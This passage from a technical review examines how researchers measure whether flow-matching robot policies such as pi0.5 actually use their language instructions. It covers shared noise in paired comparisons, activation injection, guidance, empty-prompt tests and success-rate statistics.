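| $t=0.5$ | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| $t=0.2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When little noise is added to a recorded action chunk, the instruction seems irrelevant because the noisy chunk already shows where the robot is going. If the policy had instead generated the chunk from scratch under the other instruction, the partly denoised actions might by then have been heading for a different object, such as a cup. A loss averaged over all noise levels combines levels where the instruction can still change the destination with levels where it can't.

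Patching also requires the same $\varepsilon$ and $t$ in both runs, because the activations depend on the noise as well as the text. At $t=1$ the ideal velocity is $\varepsilon$ minus the mean chunk. If the stored activation came from a run with a different $\varepsilon$, and the patched layer carried all the information about the noise, the model would predict a velocity for the wrong $\varepsilon$. This would add 2 to the average squared error of every entry, because the difference between two independent standard Gaussian numbers has variance 2. If the loss is an average over entries, the reported effects of up to about 0.35 would be hard to see against such an error. If $t$ differed between the runs, later layers would also receive the wrong noise level.

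Wulff and Cangelosi initialise all random number generators with the seed 42 and process the original and corrupted inputs as a batch, but they don't state whether both inputs received the same noise and flow time. The shared seed doesn't show that they did, because a program that draws noise for a whole batch normally draws different noise for each input. The close agreement between the two patching methods for GR00T N1.7 doesn't show it either, because both methods use the same stored activations.

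### Velocities at the same noisy action

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2026) state how they controlled the noise in *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models*. They studied Fast-WAM, a policy trained to model video as well as actions, on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. They gave the network the same noisy chunk, flow time, images and robot state twice, once with the task instruction and once with a neutral reference. They point out that this prevents independent noise and separate generation paths from confounding the difference between the two predicted velocities.

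This difference converts easily into actions. The network's best guess of the finished chunk is $\hat A = x_t - t\,v$, so at the same noisy chunk

$$v(\ell) - v(\ell') = \frac{\hat A(\ell') - \hat A(\ell)}{t}.$$

Multiplying the velocity difference by $t$ therefore gives the difference between the two predicted chunks, with its sign reversed. At $t=1$, an ideal network predicts the mean chunk for the instruction, regardless of the noise. One evaluation per instruction would then be enough to compute the difference between the means without generating any chunks, but it would not detect a change in the distribution that leaves the mean the same.

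Zhan and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.94 to 0.95 between the velocities under the task instruction and the neutral reference. The cosine can be this high even when the instruction matters, because most of a velocity at high noise is the noise itself, which both predictions have to remove. Suppose that at $t=1$ every entry of the mean chunk is $+0.16$ under one instruction and $-0.16$ under the other. The average product of matching velocity entries is $1-0.16^2$ and the average square is $1+0.16^2$, so the cosine is about 0.95 although the two mean movements are exactly opposite. The length of the difference between the velocities, converted into predicted actions, is much more informative than the cosine.

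Zhan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from another reference, the average of the velocities for eight pairs of images and instructions from the ends of episodes, all evaluated at the same noisy chunk. This average was 98.3% as long as a typical single velocity. If the parts that differ between the velocities are unrelated to each other, they make up only about 4% of a velocity's squared length. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the shared part to the transport from noise to action that any generation needs, which is also why subtracting the whole reference to remove a supposed bias damages generation.

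### Average words and masked tokens

Zhan and colleagues use the average of 8,192 encoded training instructions as their neutral reference. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) define a finer version that replaces a single input token with the average embedding of its kind, so an experimenter could neutralise "left" without changing the rest of the sentence. They argue that this keeps the input within the valid space for text or images, but Zhan and colleagues say that averaging need not produce an instruction of the kind the model knows. This caution seems right. Just as the average of points spread evenly around a circle is its centre, which is not on the circle, the average of many encoded sentences need not resemble the encoding of any sentence.

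The definition covers words, but in their experiments with $\pi_{0.5}$, Zhang and colleagues mask parts of the images. Their method is still a useful template for an instruction experiment. For each selected time step, the program predicts one action chunk from the full images and usually 100 more from randomly masked versions. It adds each masked prediction's squared difference from the first chunk to the score of every region hidden for that prediction. Using 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as a single prediction.

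Zhang and colleagues ideally want the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions. They justify the squared difference by assuming that both are Gaussian with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, in which case

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

They list the assumption of a single mode as a limitation.

The formula also uses means, whereas the program compares individual chunks. With independent noise, the expected squared difference between two chunks includes both noise variances, so a region that has no effect still gets a positive score. The algorithm as written doesn't specify the noise, but the results limit how large this problem can be. With the chosen settings, the average squared difference was about 0.001 on familiar tasks, so either the noise was independent with a standard deviation of at most about 0.022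 per command in the units used, or the runs shared at least some of their noise.

### Guidance shifts between finished chunks

Other researchers compute an instruction's effect in order to amplify it. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, generate one chunk with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The robot executes

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}),$$

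with $\omega = 1.5$ for $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$. At $\omega=1$ this is the ordinary policy, and larger values push the action further in the direction in which the instruction seemed to move it.

The difference $a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}$ is paired if the same model generates both chunks from the same noise. Its average over many noise draws estimates how far adding the instruction moves the mean chunk. Fang and colleagues describe subtracting finished chunks but do not specify the noise for $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$. Another of their models, OpenVLA-OFT, uses no noise because it predicts its chunk by regression.

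With independent noise, guidance amplifies chance differences along with the instruction effect. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ under both conditions, the guided action has variance

$$\left[(1-\omega)^2+\omega^2\right]\sigma^2 = 2.5\,\sigma^2$$

at $\omega=1.5$, which is a standard deviation 58% larger than before. With shared noise that acts identically in both branches, the variance stays at $\sigma^2$.

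The consequences are worse when there are two destinations. Suppose the policy reaches for the bowl 50% of the time without text and 90% of the time when asked for it. With independent noise, the policy reaches for the bowl without text and the cup with it in 5% of pairs. The guided action is then $1+1.5\times(-2)=-2$, which goes past the cup in the wrong direction. With shared noise and an exact one-dimensional flow, this never happens, because adding the text can only move draws from the cup to the bowl. But the 40% of draws that switch end at $+2$, beyond the bowl, so sharing the noise does not make this form of guidance safe.

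Fang and colleagues obtain the chunk without text in two ways: by giving the same model no instruction, or by training a second model on images alone. With the second model the difference has two parts:

$$a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}} = \underbrace{G(\varepsilon;o,\ell)-G(\varepsilon;o,\varnothing)}_{\text{effect of the text}} + \underbrace{G(\varepsilon;o,\varnothing)-G_{\text{vision}}(\varepsilon;o)}_{\text{difference between the models}}.$$

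$\varnothing$ stands for the missing instruction. The second part can be large even if the first model ignores its text, so a single non-zero difference no longer proves that the words had an effect. Sharing the noise also helps less, since two separately trained networks may turn the same noise into different movements.

The separate model is better suited to estimating how far an instruction moves the policy away from the usual behaviour in a scene. It never receives an unfamiliar empty instruction, and it learns the average behaviour in the scene, weighted by how often each task occurred there. For $\pi_{0.5}$, Fang and colleagues found that the separate model improved complete runs more than the empty instruction did, even though it isolates the effect of the text less well.

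### Holding the instruction fixed and changing the image

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment, varying the image while keeping the instruction and robot state fixed. They first trained a policy with a flow-matching action head on short movements in one direction, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left, then tested it on 100 cases per condition. They used the experiment to motivate a training method that teaches language and movement without images.

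| Image | Movement on the instructed side | Cosine with demonstrated movement | Separability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 0.95 | 2.35 |
| Removed | 63% | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| Same scene, but not matched to the instruction | 66% | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 | 1.03 |

The separability ratio divides the average distance between movements under different instructed directions by the average distance between movements under the same direction. The denominator works like a same-instruction baseline, although it may include differences between cases as well as noise. A ratio of 1.03 means that movements under different directions were, on average, only 3% farther apart than movements under the same direction.

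With the original images, the policy moved to the instructed side 98% of the time, but the image and the instruction indicated the same side, so either could have produced this result. When the image conflicted with the instruction, the policy moved to the instructed side in only 35% of cases. If only the image had affected the action, this rate should have been near 2%, given the 98% rate on matching pairs. The instruction therefore still had some influence, but less than the image.

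The condition without images supports this reading. If the cases are independent, random choice would be unlikely to produce 63 out of 100 ($p\approx0.01$). It is less clear how far the result applies to other policies, because Lin and colleagues tested a small model trained only on these short movements, and its training data did not include inputs without an image.

### How training can produce a policy that ignores its instruction

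*Conditioning Matters* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation, called loss collapse, for why some policies ignore their inputs. The condition in its analysis includes both images and text. If the network cannot tell two conditions apart, it has to predict the same velocity for both, and the loss is lowest when that velocity is the average target over both. The training objective then becomes that of a policy without the condition, and the network learns the overall distribution of actions in the data.

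Their example uses the instructions "move it to the left" and "move it to the right". A collapsed policy goes left and right in the same proportions as the demonstrations, whichever instruction it receives, so its instruction effect is exactly zero even though its actions vary a lot.

Dong and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a network that begins to ignore the condition gets a weaker and weaker training signal to use it. The instruction also lowers the loss only when the image does not already determine the movement. Suppose left is $-1$ and right is $+1$, and both are equally common in identical scenes. At $t=1$, the best guess without the instruction is 0, with a squared error of 1, while a network that uses the instruction can reduce the error to 0. If every scene allows only one of the two movements, the network can reduce the error to 0 from the image alone. A policy trained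 on such scenes can have a very low loss and no instruction effect. This second way of coming to ignore the instruction does not require the network to confuse any conditions, and it matches the visual shortcuts that Fang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues describe.

The remedy that Dong and colleagues propose, called Cocos, changes what shared noise means. Generation no longer starts from a standard Gaussian table but from one centred on an encoding of the condition:

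$$x_1 = m(o,\ell) + s\,\varepsilon .$$

Here $m$ is the encoding and $s$ is a fixed standard deviation. To compare two instructions, an experimenter must use the same $\varepsilon$ for both and let $m$ change. Using the same starting table $x_1$ for both would remove one of the ways the instruction affects the action, and could make the policy look less responsive than it is.

### Noise control in the five experiments

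The next table shows how the studies controlled the noise and what they compared. It omits the study by Dong and colleagues because their analysis concerns training.

| Study | Input changed | Noise in the compared runs | Draws per observation | Measure | Same-instruction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulff and Cangelosi | Instruction, in five ways | Not stated; seed 42 throughout | Not stated | Change in flow-matching loss; CKA | Not reported |
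| Zhan and colleagues | Instruction, replaced by an average | Shared, at the same noisy chunk and flow time | Not stated with the cosine | Velocity difference and cosine | Zero by design, apart from rounding |
| Fang and colleagues | Instruction removed | Not stated in the method | One chunk per branch | Difference between finished chunks | Not part of the method |
| Lin and colleagues | Image | Not given in the main description | Not given there; 100 cases per condition | Direction of movement; separability ratio | Distances within the same direction |
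| Zhang and colleagues | Image regions | Not given in the algorithm | One full and usually 100 masked predictions | Squared difference between chunks | Not part of the algorithm |

The steps recorded by Wulff and Cangelosi would be suitable for measuring the instruction effect directly. There are 10,000 steps, or about 26 per episode. If the effects at any two steps of an episode have a correlation of 0.5, each episode's steps carry only about as much information as two independent observations. That gives some 730 observations in all, from just ten tasks. Taking two steps from each of the 378 episodes, with 20 noise tables and six instructions, would require about 91,000 chunks, which would take less than two hours to generate at 67 milliseconds each. The same chunks could be used to compute paired differences and a same-instruction baseline, and to run a permutation test.

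The choice of steps matters as much as their number. Late in an episode, the gripper may already be holding the object named in the original instruction. Naming a different object then tests whether the policy will put the first one down, a more unusual task than choosing between two objects on a table. Steps from before the robot commits to an object are better for testing an object swap.

Such measurements can show that a policy's output depends on the instruction at the recorded states. If the experimenter knows where the named object is, they can also test whether the first movement points towards it. Wulff and Cangelosi's results do not show whether it does, because they compared the predicted actions only with the original demonstration.

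Tests on recorded states also don't show how an effect develops once the robot moves. Suppose a new instruction shifts the hand by 2 mm in each chunk. If nothing corrects the shift, it adds up to 6 cm over 30 chunks, enough to reach a different object. Another policy might respond to each new camera image by steering the arm back towards its familiar path, keeping the hand within a few millimetres of it. The two policies can give identical results on the recorded observations, because those all come from runs in which the robot was following the original instruction.

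## Rollout experiments: what the robot does when the instruction changes

In a rollout, the robot executes part of each action chunk before the policy receives the next image, so an experimenter can see whether a small shift in the actions grows or disappears. This feedback also makes two instructions harder to compare, because the runs no longer share an observation after the first chunk.

### What shared noise controls during a run

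Let $k$ count the policy's decisions, starting from 0. Two runs begin at the same observation, one under $\ell$ and the other under $\ell'$, and both use the noise draw $\varepsilon_k$ at decision $k$. If they have reached the observations $o_k$ and $o'_k$, the difference between their chunks has two parts:

$$A_k-A'_k=\underbrace{G(\varepsilon_k;o_k,\ell)-G(\varepsilon_k;o_k,\ell')}_{\text{effect of the text}}+\underbrace{G(\varepsilon_k;o_k,\ell')-G(\varepsilon_k;o'_k,\ell')}_{\text{effect of the observation}}.$$

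At the first decision, the second part is zero and the formula gives the ordinary paired difference. At later decisions, the action chunks would differ even if the policy had stopped responding to the text, because the images differ.

Shared noise cancels only while it affects both runs in the same way. Suppose that at decision 12 the robot is closing its gripper on the cup in one run and still moving towards the bowl in the other. The same noise table then changes when the robot grasps the cup in the first run and what path the arm takes in the second. Some cancellation may remain, since Lee and colleagues found that a noise draw pushes the arm in a similar direction under many inputs, but an experimenter can rely on it less the longer ago the runs diverged. The comparison stays unbiased whether or not the noise cancels.

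The one-draw proof also holds in a deterministic simulator. If the policy ignores the text, both runs produce the same first chunk, reach the same second observation, and so on to the end. Any difference above the numerical floor therefore proves that the text changed the actions. The experimenter has to measure this floor over whole runs, because contact between objects can amplify a rounding error until one repeat grasps the cup and the next drops it.

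To pair two rollouts, the experimenter starts both from the same saved state and uses the same noise tables, one for each decision, stored beforehand as with single chunks. Random events in the simulator need their own seed. On a physical robot, the objects can't be put back in exactly the same positions, although the noise tables still repeat exactly. Alternating which instruction runs first keeps slow changes, such as fading daylight, from affecting one instruction more than the other.

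In a simulator, the experimenter can also branch a rollout by saving the state at, say, decision 8 and continuing from there once under each instruction with the same remaining noise. The two branches then start from the same observation in the middle of the task, when the robot may already be close to an object.

### Comparing paired successes

Suppose an experimenter runs 50 such pairs and records whether the robot puts the cup on the plate. The counts are invented.

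| | Success under the changed instruction | Failure under the changed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Success under the original instruction | 31 | 11 |
| Failure under the original instruction | 2 | 6 |

The success rates are 84% and 66%. McNemar's test uses only the 13 pairs with different outcomes. If both instructions had the same success rate, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either instruction, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would have a probability of 0.02. Fisher's exact test, which treats the 100 runs as independent, gives 0.06.

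Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 8.5 to 6.7 percentage points in this example. Part of such a gain comes from sharing starting states between the two runs, because an awkward layout tends to spoil both. This part remains even after the noise stops cancelling.

The pairs must be independent, so several noise series from one starting state count together as one observation, like the frames of one episode.

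The event also has to be the same in both runs. An experimenter who counts "cup on the plate" under one instruction and "bowl on the plate" under the other is comparing two tasks, one of which may be harder. The experimenter could instead count "the gripper touches the bowl first" in both runs, since it has the same meaning under either instruction.

### Running a policy without its instruction

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran five VLAs and one policy without language input for more than 420,000 episodes, most of them for experiments on the models' internal activations. Their prompt experiments have six conditions: the correct instruction, an empty string, a negation, a phrase about how to move, such as "move slowly", a different object name, and an instruction that changes partway through the episode.

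With an empty prompt, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the original task in 6% of episodes on LIBERO Goal, 22% on Object and 62% on Spatial. The matched rates with the correct instruction were 90%, 92% and 88%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes. A larger empty-prompt batch of 500 episodes per group gave 5.8%, 31.6% and 55.0%. This batch averages over the noise well but covers only ten layouts per group, because every task started from a single fixed state.

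The differences between the groups depend largely on how clearly the scene indicates the task. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy cannot infer the intended task without the text. If each run completes at most one of the ten tasks, such a policy's average success rate cannot exceed 10%. In Object and Spatial, the layout usually identifies the task.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model without instructions to measure how well a policy can do from the scene alone. It succeeded in 44.6% of episodes on 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, against 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. On LIBERO, it matched the model trained with instructions on the Object suite, but its success rate fell to 9.8% on Goal, almost exactly the maximum for a policy without text. The table lists these results alongside tests by Fang and colleagues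 and by Grant and colleagues, who removed the text from an already trained $\pi_{0.5}$.

| LIBERO group | Trained with instructions (Lian) | Trained without (Lian) | $\pi_{0.5}$, text removed (Fang) | $\pi_{0.5}$, empty prompt (Grant, 500 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 56.6% | 31.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 68.2% | 55.0% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 71.6% | 56.6% |

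The model trained without instructions shows whether a policy can solve the benchmark without language, but not whether another policy uses language. A policy can solve Object without any words, yet $\pi_{0.5}$ loses a third or more of its successes there when the instruction is removed, so it relies on the text in some way. The two $\pi_{0.5}$ columns differ by 25 points on Object, so neither number should be treated as a fixed property of the model. The two teams may have used different software or formatted the missing instruction differently.

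SmolVLA is an even clearer case. With an empty prompt it failed in all 500 Object episodes, against 89.2% success with the correct instruction, although the scene identifies the task. It also failed all 12 times with an empty, one-token or irrelevant prompt. The policy may fail just because it cannot act on unfamiliar text, even if it doesn't normally use the meaning of the words. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem for $\pi_{0.5}$ on Goal by replacing the instruction with function words of the same token length. The policy completed 12 of 150 episodes with this filler and 139 of 150 with the real instruction.

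When $\pi_{0.5}$ received the instruction for another task on Goal, completion of the original task fell from 91.5% to zero, so the text affects its behavior in that scene. But when told not to do a task, the same policy did it in 29 of 30 episodes. It seems to have responded more to the familiar words in the instruction than to the "don't."

Grant and colleagues also tested whether the object name changes where the hand ends up, and found no significant difference in any of the three groups. In Object and Goal, the name explained about 6% and 2% of the variation in final position, no more than expected by chance with so many names. In Spatial it explained 17%, but that result is inconclusive (p = 0.067, from only 60 runs). They did not set a margin for claiming equivalence in any of the three tests.

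### Override rates and near-ties

The most striking figure in the same work is that $\pi_{0.5}$ followed another task's movement 99.6% of the time. This is the result of copying internal activations, so it doesn't measure the effect of a changed prompt. Grant and colleagues recorded activations while the policy carried out a source task, then wrote them into the action expert while the policy was attempting a different, destination task. For every step they computed

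$$\Delta_t=\cos\left(a_t,a_t^{\text{source}}\right)-\cos\left(a_t,a_t^{\text{destination}}\right),$$

where $a_t$ is the action under injection and the other two are the actions from ordinary runs of each task. The cosine compares directions only and takes no account of how far the arm moves. The override rate is the share of steps with $\Delta_t>0.05$ among those where $\Delta_t$ is outside the range from $-0.05$ to $0.05$. The alternative is to keep all steps and count those with $\Delta_t>0$.

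| Model | Near-ties excluded | Share of near-ties | All steps counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 99.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 20.9% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 60.0% | 39.5% |

For X-VLA, a smaller flow-matching policy, excluding near-ties changes the conclusion. The first rate covers only the 40% of steps where the comparison is clear, and nearly all of those favour the source task. The second rate is so close to 40% that almost none of the near-ties can have counted as overrides. Some may have been exact ties, which the rule $\Delta_t>0$ does not count as overrides. Neither percentage can be interpreted without the share of near-ties. For GR00T N1.5, the reported rate falls from 57.0% to 6.7%, but the second figure uses the velocity of the hand instead of the action vector, so near-ties don't explain the fall.

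An experimenter could use the same statistic for changed instructions, with ordinary runs under $\ell$ and $\ell'$ as the two references. Near-ties would be common early in a run, when both tasks begin with the same forward reach. The rate also needs a baseline. When Grant and colleagues injected random directions of the same size into $\pi_{0.5}$, the rate with all steps counted was about 50%, as expected by chance.

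They did not match the sampling noise in their simulations, and for injection this matters more than usual. The injected layers are the last two of the action expert, so the copied activations fix the velocity at every step, whatever the current noisy chunk looks like. If $V$ is the total movement from noise to action in the source run, then $a_{\text{source}}=\varepsilon_{\text{source}}+V$, and the injected run gives

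$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}+V=a_{\text{source}}+\left(\varepsilon_{\text{new}}-\varepsilon_{\text{source}}\right).$$

The difference between the noise draws directly changes the action. In a check with two fresh draws, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, while the action had a length of 1.03. With the source run's noise, the match was exact. The override rate stayed high despite these errors because it depends on direction over many steps, but the physical robot executes the raw values, so the tests on a real arm reused the source noise. In those tests, the injected task replaced the prompted one in 26 of 26 runs for one direction of injection and 18 of 26 for the other, compared with none of 49 runs without injection.

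In the prompt experiments, unmatched noise only reduces precision. This could hide small differences between paraphrases, but a fall from 90% to 6% would be obvious under any design.

### Asking for a different task in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test whether a policy would do something else when asked, which an empty prompt can't show. They paired new, feasible instructions with LIBERO layouts in which the policy has learned another task. The instructions for the 50 tasks refer to former background objects, alternative objects, new targets in long tasks, or objects absent from the fine-tuning data. Each policy attempts every task 50 times.

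The grounding rate is the share of runs in which the gripper touches the named object, and the success rate is the share in which the robot completes the instructed task. Fang and colleagues also compute both rates for the task the policy learned in that scene. The table gives averages over the four groups of tasks for three flow-matching policies.

| Policy | Touches the named object | Completes the new task | Touches the familiar object | Completes the familiar task |
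|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

All three policies complete the familiar task several times as often as the instructed one. They reach the right object far more often than they complete the instructed task, so a low success rate overstates how often they ignore the instruction.

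The gap between two policies also depends on the measure. On the spatial tasks, $\pi_0$ touched the named object in 70.9% of runs and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 39.3%, but their success rates were much closer, at 34.4% and 24.4%. Contact is a lenient criterion because an arm can brush against one object on its way to another. For $\pi_0$ on these tasks, the contact rates for the named and the familiar object add up to 108%, so some runs must have touched both.

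To measure an instruction's effect from a grounding rate, we also need to know how often the policy touches the same object under its familiar instruction. Fang and colleagues come close to measuring this with maps of 50 grasp positions for $\pi_{0.5}$. Under the familiar instruction, the grasps cluster tightly around the familiar object. Under a new instruction, they spread over both objects, and with no text they return mostly to the familiar one. Comparing the whole distributions reveals an effect that barely shows in the success rate.

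Removing the familiar object from the spatial scenes raised the grounding rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 39.3% to 68.5% and its success rate from 24.4% to 54.4%. Evidently, the policy could perform many of the new movements but had been moving toward the familiar object instead. However, removing it also leaves fewer objects to choose from, so the improvement may not all come from better use of the instruction.

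### Instructions that call up the wrong memorised task

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 381 rollouts in which $\pi_{0.5}$ failed a changed task. In 69% the robot followed behaviour from its training data, either the scene's original task, another demonstrated task or a mixture. In 27% it followed the changed requirement at least approximately, and in 4% it moved without a recognisable aim. GR00T N1.7 showed behaviour from training in 73% of the same tests. Some of these tests move objects and leave the instruction unchanged, so the percentages describe failures in general, not the effect of changing the instruction.

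On the Goal tasks, a changed instruction often made $\pi_{0.5}$ carry out a different memorised task, neither the original one nor the one requested. The robot failed even though the instruction had a large effect on its actions. Chen, Hou and colleagues call this instruction-action binding, meaning that the instruction determines which familiar movement the robot makes, and the camera images only adjust how the robot performs it.

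They checked part of this explanation using the policy's internal states. For each of 45 runs that had ended in the wrong memorised task, they gave the policy the original observation with each of the ten Goal instructions and ranked the tasks by how closely the resulting internal state matched the one from the failed run. The task the robot had carried out ranked first in 34 runs, compared with 22 when they compared only the wording of the instructions. When they kept the observation fixed and replaced one instruction's internal state with another's, the predicted action moved towards the second instruction's task, with a cosine of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for other tasks.

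Their policies did follow an object that had moved by 10 cm. The real robot in Grant and colleagues' experiments also reached for a moved object in its new place when they injected no activations. With injection, it went to the recorded position in all 50 runs after Grant and colleagues moved the object, because the injected activations replaced the policy's current response to the images.

If binding comes from demonstrations that always pair each instruction with one kind of movement, adding more of them should not help much. Chen, Hou and colleagues tested this on a real arm with 400 demonstrations per model. A policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts at unseen positions, while one trained on four layouts that require different reaches under the same instruction succeeded in 30. Training on matched pairs of layouts raised this to 35. For $\pi_{0.5}$, both halves of each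 training pair use the same noise and flow time, much like the two runs in a paired measurement.

### Changing the instruction partway through

An instruction's effect also depends on how far the robot has got in its current task. *DERAIL* (2026) describes experiments in which a robot starts one task and receives the instruction for another after a set number of steps. At the switch, the program discards the rest of the current chunk and clears any stored context, so a later failure can't come from old commands still in the queue. A trial counts as a success if the robot completes the second task.

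| Steps before the switch, LIBERO Goal | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.2% | 90.0% |
| 15 | 32.2% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 52.2% |
| 25 | 13.3% | 34.4% |

On tasks from CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate fell from 23.3% when the instruction changed after 9 to 15 steps to 0.8% when it changed after 21 to 27. Some of this decline may come from the difficulty of changing tasks partway through, rather than from ignoring the new instruction. A robot already holding a bowl must put it down before turning on a stove, and the demonstrations contain few examples of that.

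Predictions from single observations support the idea that the instruction loses influence over the action in at least some states. *DERAIL* compares the actions predicted for four instructions at the same observation. The four actions nearly overlap in one state near an object but point in clearly different directions in another. Inside $\pi_{0.5}$, the differences between tasks persist through the language model and become much weaker in the action expert.

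A large instruction effect on the first frame of each episode could therefore be a poor guide to the effect ten seconds later. Branching runs from several saved moments would show when the effect disappears. If the runs branching from the same moment shared noise, they would give both a paired difference in their first action chunk and a pair of outcomes for McNemar's test.

### When actions and outcomes disagree

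A policy can respond measurably to new words and still fail the new task because its next actions cancel the response. Suppose again that a changed instruction moves the hand 2 mm sideways in every chunk, and that at each decision the policy removes a fifth of the hand's distance $y_k$ from the familiar path:

$$y_{k+1}=0.8\,y_k+2\ \text{mm}.$$

The hand settles 10 mm from the path, where the correction equals the push. If the named object is 15 cm away, the robot never reaches it, although a test with shared noise detects the shift at every decision. But near a boundary between two objects, the same 2 mm difference between chunks can change which object the robot reaches. It moves the hand slightly towards the bowl, the next image shows the hand nearer the bowl, and the policy continues in that direction.

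Experiments that enlarge the shift suggest that in many runs it is in the right direction but too small. In the CALVIN runs where the instruction switched after 15 to 21 steps, pushing the action of $\pi_{0.5}$ away from the actions predicted for competing instructions raised success from 5.8% to 54.6%. Fang and colleagues' guidance method, which amplifies the difference between actions with and without text, raised the grounding rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-CF from 30.8% to 40.5% without further training. Such methods can't help when the instruction triggers the wrong memorised task, or when the robot reaches the right object and drops it.

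The reverse disagreement occurs when a task doesn't need the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of the Object episodes with an empty prompt. The empty prompt may have changed the robot's actions in those episodes, but not enough to stop it from finishing the task. Wulff and Cangelosi found that an empty string caused the largest change in the representations of GR00T N1.7 on the Long tasks. In tests by Grant and colleagues, the earlier GR00T N1.5 completed 67% of such tasks without text and 83% with it. The two findings are compatible, but they come from different versions of the model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

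Prediction error on recorded data can mislead in a similar way. Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions, and its action loss on two large robot datasets was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for training with instructions. In a simulator with unfamiliar scenes, the model almost never succeeded, while their baseline trained with instructions had an average success rate of 55.2%.

A success rate depends on both what the policy chooses to do and how well it does it. The policy in the earlier example reaches for the bowl 50% of the time when asked for the cup and 90% when asked for the bowl. If 60% of its grasps hold, it succeeds in 30% of cup tasks and 54% of bowl tasks. A gripper that never drops anything raises these rates to 50% and 90%, even though the instruction affects the choice of object exactly as before. Counting how often the hand reaches for the bowl under each instruction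 gives 50% and 90% with either gripper.

The success rate can also stay constant while behaviour changes completely. A policy that fetches whichever object the instruction names, cup or bowl, scores 100% under both instructions. A policy that ignores the text also scores 100% if the evaluator tests each instruction only in a scene where the policy would have fetched the named object anyway.
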